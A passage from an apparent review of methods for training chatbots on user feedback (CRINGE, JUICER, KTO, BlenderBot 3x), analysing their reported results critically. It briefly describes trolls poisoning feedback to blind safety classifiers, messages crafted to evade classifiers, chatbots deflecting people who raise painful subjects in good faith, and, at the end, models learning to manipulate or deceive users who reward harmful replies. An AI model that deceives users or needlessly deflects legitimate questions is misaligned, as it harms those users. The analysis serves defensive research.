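The model learns from liked replies through the ordinary imitation loss, $L_{\text{CE}}$. The total loss is $L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha L_{\text{CR}}$, where $L_{\text{CR}}$ is the loss on the bad examples and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

Suppose the model begins its answer about rice with "Sure", which has a score of 3, and the method picks "No", which has a score of 2, as the alternative. The loss is $\ln(1+e) \approx 1.31$. To keep the example simple, assume training changes only the score for "Sure". When that score has fallen to 1, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.31$. If the model had to choose between only these two words, it would have picked "Sure" 73% of the time at first and would now pick it 27% of the time. The pressure on the scores also falls from 0.73 to 0.27, so training changes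 them less once the bad word ranks clearly below a likely alternative.

The method then moves on to the next token of the reply, "just", and contrasts it with something else the model might have written after "Sure,". Nobody checks the alternatives, so if the random draw at the first word had picked "Yes", training would have made the model more likely to give the same dangerous advice in different words. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is already good enough to offer reasonable alternatives. That assumption is plausible for insults, since most of the likely continuations of a conversation are not insults, but less so for food hygiene, where a model that has the facts wrong may have several likely ways of stating the same error.

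### Training on the model's own labelled replies

"Iterative" in the name refers to a loop. After the first round of training, the researchers had the new model answer the prompts in the training data again. A classifier labelled these answers good or bad, and the researchers added them to the data and retrained the model. People could do the labelling, but a classifier can label far more replies at little cost. The loop improves on a fixed set of examples because it finds the mistakes the current model still makes.

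It can also amplify the classifier's mistakes. For example, a model's replies to hostile messages might be 65% decent, 30% openly abusive and 5% veiled insults, which the classifier mistakes for decent replies. The classifier would score this model as 70% safe. If training removes all the open abuse and leaves the rest in proportion, the score rises to 100%, while veiled insults grow from 5% of replies to about 7%. The model is much safer, but the classifier misses all the failures that remain. The next round then adds the veiled insults to the training data as good examples.

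Trolls could use live feedback to create such a blind spot, as the gaslight trolls did in SafetyMix, and the classifier would then mislabel every such reply the model generated. Adolphs and colleagues assumed honest labels but warn that data from real users might need cleaning first. A developer could limit the damage by having people label a sample of the new replies in every round.

### How CRINGE compared with the other methods

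Adolphs and colleagues repeated the test with toxic Wikipedia comments, starting from a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot model. In the table, the first column of results comes from the safety classifier that Arora and colleagues used, and the second from Perspective API, an unrelated tool for detecting toxic text. F1 measures word overlap between the model's replies and a person's in ordinary conversation, which helps detect whether a model has become safer only because its replies are no longer useful.

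| Method | Safe, first classifier | Safe, Perspective API | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | – | 15.4 |
| PACER | 73.1% | – | 15.5 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | – | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The 99.9% in the first column deserves little weight, because the same classifier had labelled the model's replies during the repeated training. In the Director study, this classifier's safety scores were also about 20 points higher than people's. Perspective API is a fairer test, and Director did as well as repeated CRINGE on it. CRINGE was slightly ahead on a second set of prompts, at 99.6% to 97.7%. The results are good evidence that training on bad examples makes a model safer than reranking does, but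 they do not show that CRINGE is clearly safer than Director.

Some of the safe replies are also evasive. The CRINGE model answered one obscene message by saying it was sorry the user felt that way, then asking if he had any pets and mentioning its cat. This is a reasonable way to handle abuse, but F1 on ordinary chat would not show whether the model also deflects serious questions about unpleasant subjects.

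### Which kind of feedback helps most?

In the tests above, the labels marked whether text was toxic. Chatbot users complain about many other things, and they can say more than "good" or "bad". Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, compared several kinds of feedback on chatbots that search the internet. They first had 152 crowdworkers suggest tasks a chatbot should be able to help with, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. People then chatted with the bots about 1,108 of these tasks and judged every reply. The resulting dataset, FITS, has more than 14,000 conversations.

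People who disliked a reply explained in their own words what was wrong and then chose which part of the system had caused the problem. If the search query was poor, they wrote a better one. If the chatbot had overlooked something useful in the search results, they selected the right passage. Otherwise they wrote the reply it should have given. The conversation then continued with the correction in place, so the bad reply did not spoil the rest of it.

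The researchers tried this feedback on two models of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. SeeKeR works in separate steps: it writes a query, extracts the relevant knowledge from the results, and only then composes a reply. After training, new conversations with crowdworkers gave these shares of good replies:

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
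| Ratings, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Ratings, with fine-tuning on the best drafts | 36.4% | – |
| Ratings, with Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Feedback on parts of the system | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Feedback on parts and ratings, with Director | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Feedback on parts of the system helped both models more than any other single kind, probably because it applied directly to the component that had failed. It cut the share of SeeKeR's replies that users blamed on a bad search query from 11.9% to 8.6%. Adding ratings through Director gave the best results.

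Training on ratings worked better than training on corrected replies for SeeKeR but worse for BlenderBot 2, so the study does not show which is more valuable. There were also many more ratings. In the first round of training data, all 38,523 chatbot messages had a rating, but people had written corrected replies for only 6,601. A correction contains more information than a rating but takes much longer to write.

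The design of the chatbot mattered more than any of the feedback. Without feedback, SeeKeR's share of good replies was 16 points higher than BlenderBot 2's, which is more than BlenderBot 2 gained from the best combination of feedback. A higher share of good replies did not always make people happier with the conversation as a whole. Training SeeKeR on ratings with Director barely changed its overall score, from 3.52 out of 5 to 3.48. Adding feedback on parts of the system raised the score to 3.73.

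Xu and colleagues paid the people who gave all this feedback, and they recognise that demands for detail could drive unpaid users away.

Adolphs and colleagues later tested CRINGE on the FITS ratings, starting from BlenderBot 2. They measured word overlap between the model's replies and people's corrected ones, and the methods differed less than they had on toxic prompts. Averaged over all the test sets, reranking scored 16.0, unlikelihood training and the best version of Director both scored 17.5, and CRINGE scored 17.8. Repeating the CRINGE loop did not change the average and lowered the score on unfamiliar topics from 18.4 to 17.8. A loop that works well for toxicity, which a classifier can often recognise, may therefore help little with ordinary complaints.

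### Turning criticism into a better reply

Free-text comments performed poorly in the FITS comparison, perhaps because of how the researchers used them. They trained the model to predict each comment as a second task, as Hancock and colleagues had done with the self-feeding chatbot. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) instead used the comments to work out what the chatbot should have said.

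The JUICER system works in four steps. First, the developer uses a small number of rated and corrected replies to train two helper models. One is a satisfaction classifier, like the self-feeding chatbot's. The other is a reply corrector, which uses a conversation, a bad reply and the user's criticism to write a better reply. Second, the classifier labels each unrated reply as good or bad. Third, the corrector rewrites the bad ones. Fourth, the developer retrains the chatbot on the good replies and the rewrites.

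The third step needs care because many complaints don't indicate what a better reply would be. If a chatbot abruptly drops the subject of fruit and the user suggests going back to it, perhaps to talk about fruit drinks, the corrector can write a reply about fruit drinks. A complaint like "You are talking nonsense!" would not help it. Shi and colleagues therefore kept only complaints that closely matched what the chatbot said next, which suggested that it had been able to act on them. This left about 62% of cases. For each one, the corrector wrote 60 candidate replies, and the satisfaction classifier chose the best or rejected them all.

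Because real ratings are scarce, the researchers hid 80% of the ratings and corrections in FITS but kept the free-text comments. BlenderBot 2's share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 39.4% with the remaining corrections alone, to 41.9% with JUICER, and to 45.5% when they also used Director to train on the bad replies. That is close to the 47.0% that Director had reached with all the feedback, so in this setting comments could replace most of the missing labels.

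The setting was favourable, though, because FITS was designed so that an explanation followed every bad reply. There, the satisfaction classifier was about 75% accurate when it was given only the conversation and the reply, and about 95% accurate when it was also given the user's next message. In the public deployment of BlenderBot 3, users could say whatever they liked. On 923 replies from that deployment, adding the next message raised the classifier's balanced accuracy only from 56.6% to 59.7%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on good and bad replies, so random guessing would score 50%. The classifier had not been trained on these conversations and might improve if it were, but without that training it would label them little better than chance.

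Even with an accurate classifier, the developer would not know whether to act on a complaint. Shi and colleagues assumed that users meant well, and JUICER treats a user's feedback as correct when it rewrites a bad reply. A developer would therefore have to check the rewrites against its own safety rules before training on them.

### Learning from single ratings with KTO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of replies to the same prompt. A thumbs up or down applies to one reply, and a developer usually has no second reply to compare it with.

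Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. The method keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, it computes

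$$r = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the frozen copy. A positive $r$ means that training has made the reply more likely. The losses are

$$L_{\text{liked}} = \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big], \qquad L_{\text{disliked}} = \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big].$$

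Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0 and 1, $\beta$ controls how quickly it flattens, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the weights of liked and disliked replies. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted in general. The method estimates it by pairing each prompt with a reply to another prompt.

For a liked reply of 50 tokens, with $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1, the loss starts at 0.5 because $r$ and $z_0$ are both zero. If training makes each token about 22% more likely, $r$ rises to 10 and the loss falls to $1 - \sigma(1) \approx 0.27$. But if the reply also becomes more likely by the same factor for unrelated prompts, $z_0$ is also 10 and the loss is still 0.5. So the model has to learn what made the reply suitable for its own prompt. For a disliked reply, the signs are reversed. KTO makes that reply less likely without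 specifying a replacement, so the model has to learn what to say instead from the liked replies.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with each method. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. With only one reply per prompt, which halved the data and removed every pair, the model still scored 50.0% with KTO. In another experiment, they discarded 90% of the good examples and KTO still did better than DPO. These tests show that KTO does not depend on pairs. However, the data came from existing collections of comparisons, split into single replies, rather than from live feedback. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning and programming, but not safety.

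The weights matter when one kind of rating is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that good examples carry between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as bad ones. With ten dislikes for every like, each like would count 10 to 15 times as much as a dislike. They suggest that a developer who mainly wants to prevent toxic replies might do better giving the bad examples more total weight.

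KTO also has some tolerance for wrong labels. Because the curve is flat at both ends, an example that conflicts strongly with what the model has learned has little effect on training. Suppose a troll gave a thumbs up to an insult, and other examples have since made that insult so unlikely that $\beta(r - z_0) = -5$. The troll's rating now has about one thirty-eighth of the effect it had at the start. The same mechanism can suppress a rare but correct rating, such as the only complaint about a subtle danger, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may fail to learn difficult examples. KTO also doesn't protect against trolls who supply most of the ratings on a topic, because every example has its full effect at the start, and a false label loses influence only if honest ones move the model in the opposite direction.

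When ratings contradict each other and both weights are equal, KTO favours the majority, whereas DPO can in some circumstances favour the minority. Favouring the majority is an advantage if the minority is careless or hostile, but a drawback if the minority sees a real harm that others miss. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### What researchers use now

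By 2026, KTO had become a standard choice for unpaired ratings in published research. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a theoretical survey from 2026, lists it as the method for binary feedback, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) names KTO and the related BCO as the two representative methods for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Researchers have also applied KTO beyond chat. *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that do not write from left to right. Other studies have used it to examine what models learn from simulated users.

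KTO's large advantage over DPO in the original paper does not seem to be general. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compared the two on programming, using the same pool of candidate programs. DPO was trained on pairs of programs, one that passed its tests and one that failed, while KTO was trained on each program separately, labeled with its result. Their scores differed by at most 0.012 on each of seven measures. KTO's main advantage is therefore that it can use data that DPO can't.

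A developer can also use DPO with single ratings, by training a reward model on them and, as Jin and colleagues did, pairing the replies it scores highest and lowest. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* takes a similar approach with signals such as mouse movements. It uses DPO rather than reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new replies and is adjusted according to the reward model's scores, because reinforcement learning takes more computation and is often sensitive to its settings. Reinforcement learning is still in use, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents DPO and KTO as widening the choice of methods without making it obsolete, and *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests it alongside KTO and DPO.

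For live feedback, the choice between KTO and BCO depends partly on how many ratings are false. BCO's loss for a liked reply is $-\ln \sigma(r - \delta)$, where $\delta$ is its reference point and $r$ already includes the factor $\beta$. This curve does not flatten out when $r$ contradicts the label. As a liked reply drops from the reference point to 5 units below it, its pull on the model rises from 0.5 to 0.99 under BCO but falls from 0.25 to 0.007 under KTO. A model trained with BCO would therefore keep learning from the lone correct complaint about a subtle danger, but also from the troll. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a similar logarithmic curve in KTO, and the score on school maths fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. That is evidence for the flatter curve on noisy comparisons, but they did not test either curve on deliberately false ratings.

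## Did training on live feedback make BlenderBot safer?

Meta combined user filtering, paid labels and CRINGE in BlenderBot 3x, which it presented in June 2023. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' ratings and crowdworkers' labels, used it to label BlenderBot 3's logged replies as good or bad, and trained the new bot on those labeled replies. In ordinary conversations, the new bot gave far fewer bad replies than BlenderBot 3. It is less clear whether it behaved better with hostile users, because the researchers tested that only on a smaller model. That model became safer only after they taught it what to say instead of an offensive reply.

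"Safe" in this study means inoffensive, so the term does not cover dangerous advice such as reheating day-old rice.

### Filtering users or paying for labels

The reward model was a 400-million-parameter classifier that labelled a message good or bad in its context. The researchers compared several sets of training data. One contained 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the deployment. Another contained the same ratings, minus those from users who disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions. A third contained 22,928 messages that crowdworkers had labelled, usually with three workers per message.

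For the good-or-bad test, the researchers used only messages on which three crowdworkers had agreed. The safe-or-unsafe test used a public dataset:

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
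| Crowdworkers' labels, ratings and public safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

The filter improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while replacing the ratings with paid labels improved it by 8.1. Xu and colleagues set aside 8% of the labelled messages, about 1,830, for testing and counted only those with unanimous labels. The filter's gain is therefore at most 24 messages and could be partly chance.

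The gain from removing dishonest users may have been small because most mistaken ratings came from honest disagreement, as the earlier comparison of users with crowdworkers suggested. Most users had also given too few ratings for a filter to assess their reliability.

A small set of paid labels beat a much larger set of ratings. With 1,931 labelled messages (roughly 5,800 paid judgments, at three per message), the reward model scored 82.5%, compared with 80.7% from about 80,000 ratings. Adding the ratings to this small set raised the score to 83.8%. With about 7,700 or more labelled messages, adding the ratings changed the score by at most half a point in either direction.

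The comparison favours the paid labels because crowdworkers also set the correct answers in the test. A model trained on crowdworkers' labels had learned their preferences, while users may have cared about different things. Still, a developer who wants to predict careful outside judgment would do better to buy a few thousand labels than to rely on a filter.

The ratings were even less useful for recognising unsafe messages. SafetyMix took its standard messages from the public dataset, and about one in ten of those is unsafe. A program that called every message safe would therefore be right about 90% of the time, compared with 79% using users' ratings. Adding filtered ratings to the paid labels lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 87.6%. Public safety datasets, including the training portion of this one, raised it to 98.2%. The researchers used that version from then on, although it was slightly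 worse at telling good replies from bad.

### Which messages to train on

The researchers tried out ways of using the deployment data on the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, which was cheaper to train than the full model. They measured the share of its new replies that the reward model judged good, and the word overlap (F1) between its replies and ones that members of the lab had provided:

| Training data added | Judged good by reward model | F1 |
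|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Rated replies only, with CRINGE | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Replies labelled by a reward model trained on ratings, with CRINGE | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Replies labelled good by the full reward model | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Replies labelled good or bad by the full reward model, with CRINGE | 90.4% | 17.5 |
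| The same, repeated for a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Every row from the third onwards also includes the public datasets, so the second row is the fairest starting point.

Training the model to imitate users made it worse on both measures. Crowdworkers had judged a third of users' messages bad, and people testing a research demo don't talk the way Meta wanted its bot to. Imitation had worked in LIGHT because the players were in character. Training on everything the bot had said made little difference, since the data mixed its good replies with its bad ones.

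Training only on the replies that people had rated raised the reward model's score but reduced word overlap. The method in the next row did much better with the same ratings. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings, then used it to label the bot's other replies. This gave the chatbot far more examples, because users had rated fewer than 4% of its messages. It probably also removed some errors, since one mistaken thumbs down has little influence on a reward model that learns from many people's ratings.

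Adding negative examples barely changed the reward model's score, from 90.3% to 90.4%, but raised F1 from 16.6 to 17.5. F1 is the more independent measure, because the reward model had also labelled the data used to train the chatbot. But F1 is crude, since a good reply may use none of the words in the lab's version. Xu and colleagues found that the two measures generally rose together across the models they tried.

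For two rounds of training, the last row, the paper's table lists a score of 94.5%, but its text gives 90.4%, which is the table's score for one round. The 90.4% is probably a slip, because the text pairs it with an F1 of 17.76, which the table lists for two rounds. If 90.4% were correct, the second round would not have raised the reward model's score.

### Better conversation without better safety

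To test whether these models were also safer, the researchers sorted points in the logged conversations into four levels. At level 0, the original safety classifier had flagged nothing in the conversation. At levels 1 and 2 it had flagged at least 1% of the messages, and at level 3 at least 5%. For levels 2 and 3, the researchers also used only points where the reward model had rated the bot's original reply as bad. Each model generated new replies at these points, and the researchers classified them with an updated safety classifier.

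In the table, the second row is the model after one round of training on good and bad replies. Each row below it adds something to that training:

| Model | Judged good | F1 | Safe, level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 (3 billion parameters) | 83.3% | 16.5 | 98.2% | 90.0% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Trained on good and bad replies | 90.4% | 17.5 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
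| + unsafe replies as negative examples | 71.3% | 12.3 | 98.0% | 90.4% | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| + one canned reply in unsafe contexts | 39.7% | 13.8 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| + varied canned replies in unsafe contexts | 87.7% | 15.6 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| + the same, discouraged in safe contexts | 90.4% | 17.2 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| + the same, and unsafe replies as negative examples | 88.8% | 17.4 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

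Training on good and bad replies improved the model's conversation but did not make it safer. At level 3, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. All the safety figures are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 replies per level and a fall from about 321 safe replies to 299. That drop could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement at any level.

This is surprising, because the reward model had trained on safety datasets and could tell safe messages from unsafe ones in the public test. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that a "good" or "bad" label covers much more than safety. Crowdworkers had judged 16.9% of the bot's messages bad but only 1.1% inappropriate, so only about one bad example in 15 could help the model learn about offensiveness. Most of the others trained it to make sense and to respond to what the user had just said. That training may even make the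 model less safe with hostile users, because when a user invites it to insult someone, the most responsive reply is an insult.

The other reason is that some replies labelled good were still unsafe, and the model learned to imitate them.

### Why penalising unsafe replies produced nonsense

To fix this, Xu and colleagues found the bot's unsafe replies and added them as negative examples with CRINGE. This only brought safety at level 3 back to about where it had started, while the share of replies judged good fell from 90.4% to 71.3% and the model often wrote incoherent text. They think the model had too few examples of what to say on sensitive subjects, since the penalty taught it only what to avoid.

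The way CRINGE works makes this plausible. Suppose a user asks what the bot thinks of journalists, and it replies, "They are all liars." CRINGE might contrast "They" with "I", "are" with "have", "all" with "not", and "liars" with "very". Each alternative could begin a sensible reply, but CRINGE doesn't train the model on the rest of that reply. The penalty makes each word of the insult less likely without teaching the model a sentence to say instead.

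The last row of the table supports this explanation. For that test, the researchers again used unsafe replies as negative examples, but they had also taught the model a safe reply for such contexts. The share judged good was 88.8% instead of 71.3%, so the penalty did little damage once the model had learned a safe alternative. The problem also did not appear in the 2022 tests of CRINGE on toxic comments, so the method does not always cause it. The mix of training examples seems to matter a great deal.

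### Teaching the model when to change the subject

The remedy that worked was "baked-in" safety, which *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) had proposed in an earlier project at the same lab. During training, the developer uses a safety classifier to find dangerous examples and replaces the reply in each with a harmless one. The model learns to give harmless replies itself, so it doesn't need the classifier when in use.

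This has an advantage over a separate classifier if the developer publishes the model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the classifier. It also has an advantage over deleting abusive text from the training data. Xu and colleagues pointed out that chatbots often copy words from the messages they receive, so a model that has never seen abuse may repeat it back to the user.

For BlenderBot 3x, the researchers replaced the bot's unsafe replies in conversations with "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" The small model's safety at level 3 rose to 99.4%. But the sentence appeared so often in training that the model also used it in harmless conversations, and the reward model classified only 39.7% of its replies as good. The 2020 paper had already warned that a bot that evades every message is inoffensive but far from engaging.

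The researchers then varied the wording and had each canned reply name something from the user's last message. If the user had mentioned Paris, the reply might begin, "Talking about Paris in this context seems to be a sensitive subject." This helped the model connect the reply to its context, and the share of replies judged good recovered to 87.7%. The model still changed the subject too often, as its low F1 of 15.6 suggests.

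The final step was to add canned replies in safe conversations as negative examples. The model learned not to call Paris a sensitive subject when a user asked about hotels there, but to keep giving that reply when a user was starting a racist joke about Paris. CRINGE worked well for this because the model had plenty of ordinary replies to use instead when discussing hotels. After this step, the model reached 99.6% safety at level 3. In total, 90.4% of its replies were judged good, the same as before the safety training, and its F1 was slightly lower.

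A chatbot trained on feedback needs examples of the right reply in dangerous contexts and examples of contexts where that reply is wrong, and a thumbs down alone doesn't provide either.

The 99.6% is less impressive as a measure of how well the model deals with hostile people. The updated classifier that judged the replies had also picked out the unsafe training examples, and a polite request to change the subject will pass almost any test for offensiveness. The figure shows that the model had learned to deflect when it should. Xu and colleagues don't report how often it deflected at each level, or how it treated people who raised a painful subject in good faith. A woman who wants to talk about racist abuse at work may use many of the same words as someone trying to provoke the bot. If the bot told her that racism seems to be a sensitive subject, the classifier would count the reply as safe.

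### A classifier tested on its predecessor's mistakes

Meta also retrained the safety classifier that screens messages while the chatbot is running, adding labelled messages from the deployment to the older training sets. The scores below are F1 for detecting unsafe messages, which is different from the word-overlap F1 above. This F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags:

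$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Test messages | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 deployment | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Crowdworkers trying to provoke a chatbot | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Crowdworkers' messages, standard | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Crowdworkers' messages, written to fool a classifier | 86.2 | 78.7 |

The jump from 51.4 to 98.4 exaggerates the improvement because the old classifier was already screening the bot's drafts during deployment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that any unsafe bot replies in the deployment data are ones the old classifier had missed.

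Suppose the bot drafts 1,000 unsafe replies and the old classifier stops 900 of them. The log contains the other 100. Testing the old classifier on these gives it a recall of zero, although it stopped 90% of unsafe replies in use. A new classifier that catches 98 of the 100 looks far better. But if it would catch only 80% of the 900 that the old one stopped, it would let through 182 unsafe replies in total, against 100 before. The log can't show whether this has happened. (The real score was well above zero, presumably because the test also included users' messages, which appear in the log whether or not the classifier flagged them.)

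The new classifier did as well as the old one on three older datasets, but it scored 7.5 points lower on an older set of messages that crowdworkers wrote to fool a classifier. If precision and recall were equal in each test, the old classifier missed about 14% of the unsafe messages in that set and the new one about 21%. This drop matters because a determined troll would send messages designed to get past a classifier. Xu and colleagues write that safety on standard public datasets "remains unaffected", which overlooks this result.

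Retraining on live data was still sensible. The classifier scored 80 to 94 on other datasets but 51 on the failures in its own service, and labelled conversations from that service are the natural way to improve that score. The developer should also keep testing on hard cases from elsewhere, because a log contains few examples of what the old filter was good at stopping. The small model's 99.6% should be read with the weaker score on evasive abuse in mind, since the new classifier produced that figure.

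### The full-size model

To make BlenderBot 3x, the researchers started again from OPT-175B, the language model behind BlenderBot 3. They fine-tuned it in three rounds of CRINGE training on the original crowdworkers' data and on good and bad replies from the deployment.

Crowdworkers then judged replies that the old and new models wrote in 213 of the logged conversations. None of these had been used to train the reward model:

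| Crowdworkers' judgment | BlenderBot 3 | 3x, one round | 3x, two rounds | 3x, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85.3% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Ignores the last message | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Repetitive | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Other fault | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

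Bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. These figures come from human judgments, unlike the scores for the small model. A drop in inappropriate replies accounts for only a tenth of the improvement. Most of it came from more replies staying on topic, making sense and taking account of what the user had just said.

It is harder to tell whether the fall in inappropriate replies from 1.3% to 0.4% is reliable, because the paper gives the number of conversations but not the number of replies. The entry of 0.2% implies at least 400 replies. With 400, inappropriate replies would have fallen from about five to one or two, which could easily be chance. If crowdworkers judged every bot message in conversations of average length, there would have been about 2,600 replies, and inappropriate ones would have fallen from 34 to 10, which is very unlikely to be chance.

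The first round of training did not reduce inappropriate replies and increased nonsense. After examining the errors, the researchers added hand-written rules for the second round to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, which the reward model had failed to detect. They also kept only examples that the reward model labelled with a probability above 80%. The later gains may therefore have come as much from better labels as from repeating the training. A developer copying the method would need people to review the results of each round.

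Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of Meta's newer Llama models on the data behind BlenderBot 3, excluding the deployment data. Crowdworkers judged only 72.3% and 75.8% of the Llama models' replies good, perhaps because Llama's pre-training had not focused on dialogue. Yet only 0.6% and 0.9% were inappropriate, compared with 1.3% of BlenderBot 3's. As with the small model, better conversation did not come with less offensive replies.

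### What users thought of the new model

Meta also put BlenderBot 3x on the public website and compared it with BlenderBot 3, using ratings from 957 conversations. Users liked 3.47% of the new model's messages and disliked 1.40%. They liked 2.12% of the old model's messages and disliked 1.63%.

If the conversations were of average length and split evenly between the models, each model sent about 5,800 messages. Likes would then have risen from about 120 to 200, which is probably more than chance, though a few enthusiastic users could account for much of the increase. Dislikes would have fallen from about 95 to 81, which could easily be chance.

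Reports of inappropriate messages fell from 0.15% to 0.07%, or from about nine reports to four. These counts are too small to establish much, especially since users of the original deployment had reported only a small fraction of the inappropriate replies they received. Users and crowdworkers also disagreed about some faults. Users marked the new model's messages as nonsensical and repetitive more often than the old one's, although these numbers are small too.

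Both models used the updated safety classifier in this comparison, so it is a fair test of the retrained model but doesn't measure the new classifier's contribution. Xu and colleagues argue that the fall in inappropriate replies would have looked larger against the original system. That is possible, but the old model's rate of reports was higher here with the new classifier (0.15%) than during the original deployment with the old one (0.10%). The difference may come from small numbers or from a change in who was using the site.

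### The missing test with hostile users

Crowdworkers judged the large model only in contexts that the researchers considered safe. The researchers tested only the small model in hostile contexts (levels 1 to 3), and an automatic classifier scored its responses. The paper nevertheless claims that BlenderBot 3x produces "safer responses than BlenderBot 3 in challenging situations", and Meta's project page by Xu and colleagues repeats the claim.

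The small model's 99.6% can't support that claim unless the large model had the same safety training, and the paper does not indicate that it did. It describes training the large model with good and bad labels from the reward model and the updated safety classifier, but does not mention canned replies for unsafe contexts. The description may have left them out. If it is complete, the large model's training most resembled that of the small models whose safety at level 3 was 59.8% and 64.8%.

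The missing test matters more because of how the researchers filtered the training data. They discarded good replies to users who had sent unsafe messages, while the description mentions no such rule for bad replies. This kept the model from imitating replies that had gone along with abuse, but it would also have removed examples of the bot answering abusive people well, leaving mainly negative examples in hostile conversations. Penalising unsafe replies without teaching alternatives had led the small model to produce incoherent replies. The large model showed no such problem in safe contexts, but the problem would be more likely to appear in hostile ones.

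The updated classifier checked BlenderBot 3x's draft replies before the public saw them, and it would have blocked some of the unsafe ones. A hostile user might therefore have had a safer experience than with the original system, even if the model itself was no safer. Having people judge the complete system's replies in adversarial conversations would have settled this.

### Did the feedback have to come from users?

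The study does not show how much users' ratings helped BlenderBot 3x. The chatbot learned from a reward model that combined the ratings with crowdworkers' labels and public safety datasets, and the researchers never trained a comparison chatbot with a reward model that used crowdworkers' labels alone. The ratings may have made little difference, since adding filtered ratings to the crowdworkers' labels improved the reward model's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

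The conversations themselves were probably more valuable. The researchers learned from them what people wanted to discuss and where the bot failed, and labels from paid workers on those failures improved both the reward model and the safety classifier. Training the small model on public dialogue datasets brought no gain. Xu and colleagues attribute this to those conversations being too different from the ones in deployment.

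In *Import AI 332*, Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called the research a nice study of the value of human feedback, but regretted that Meta had not also tried artificial conversations and ratings. Without that comparison, he argued, the study shows that conversations and ratings help, but not that they have to come from real people. The objection is fair, although artificial users would have to misbehave as real ones do, and a developer would need real conversations to check that.

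Meta released the conversations, ratings and crowdworkers' labels, so other researchers can try some of these comparisons. But neither the paper nor the project page lists the trained BlenderBot 3x model among the releases, and outsiders can't run the missing test with hostile users without it.

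## What does a model learn when users reward harmful replies?

BlenderBot 3x learned largely from the labels of crowdworkers, who had nothing to gain or lose from the conversations they judged. Training directly on users' ratings carries another risk, because people sometimes sincerely like a reply that harms them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why.

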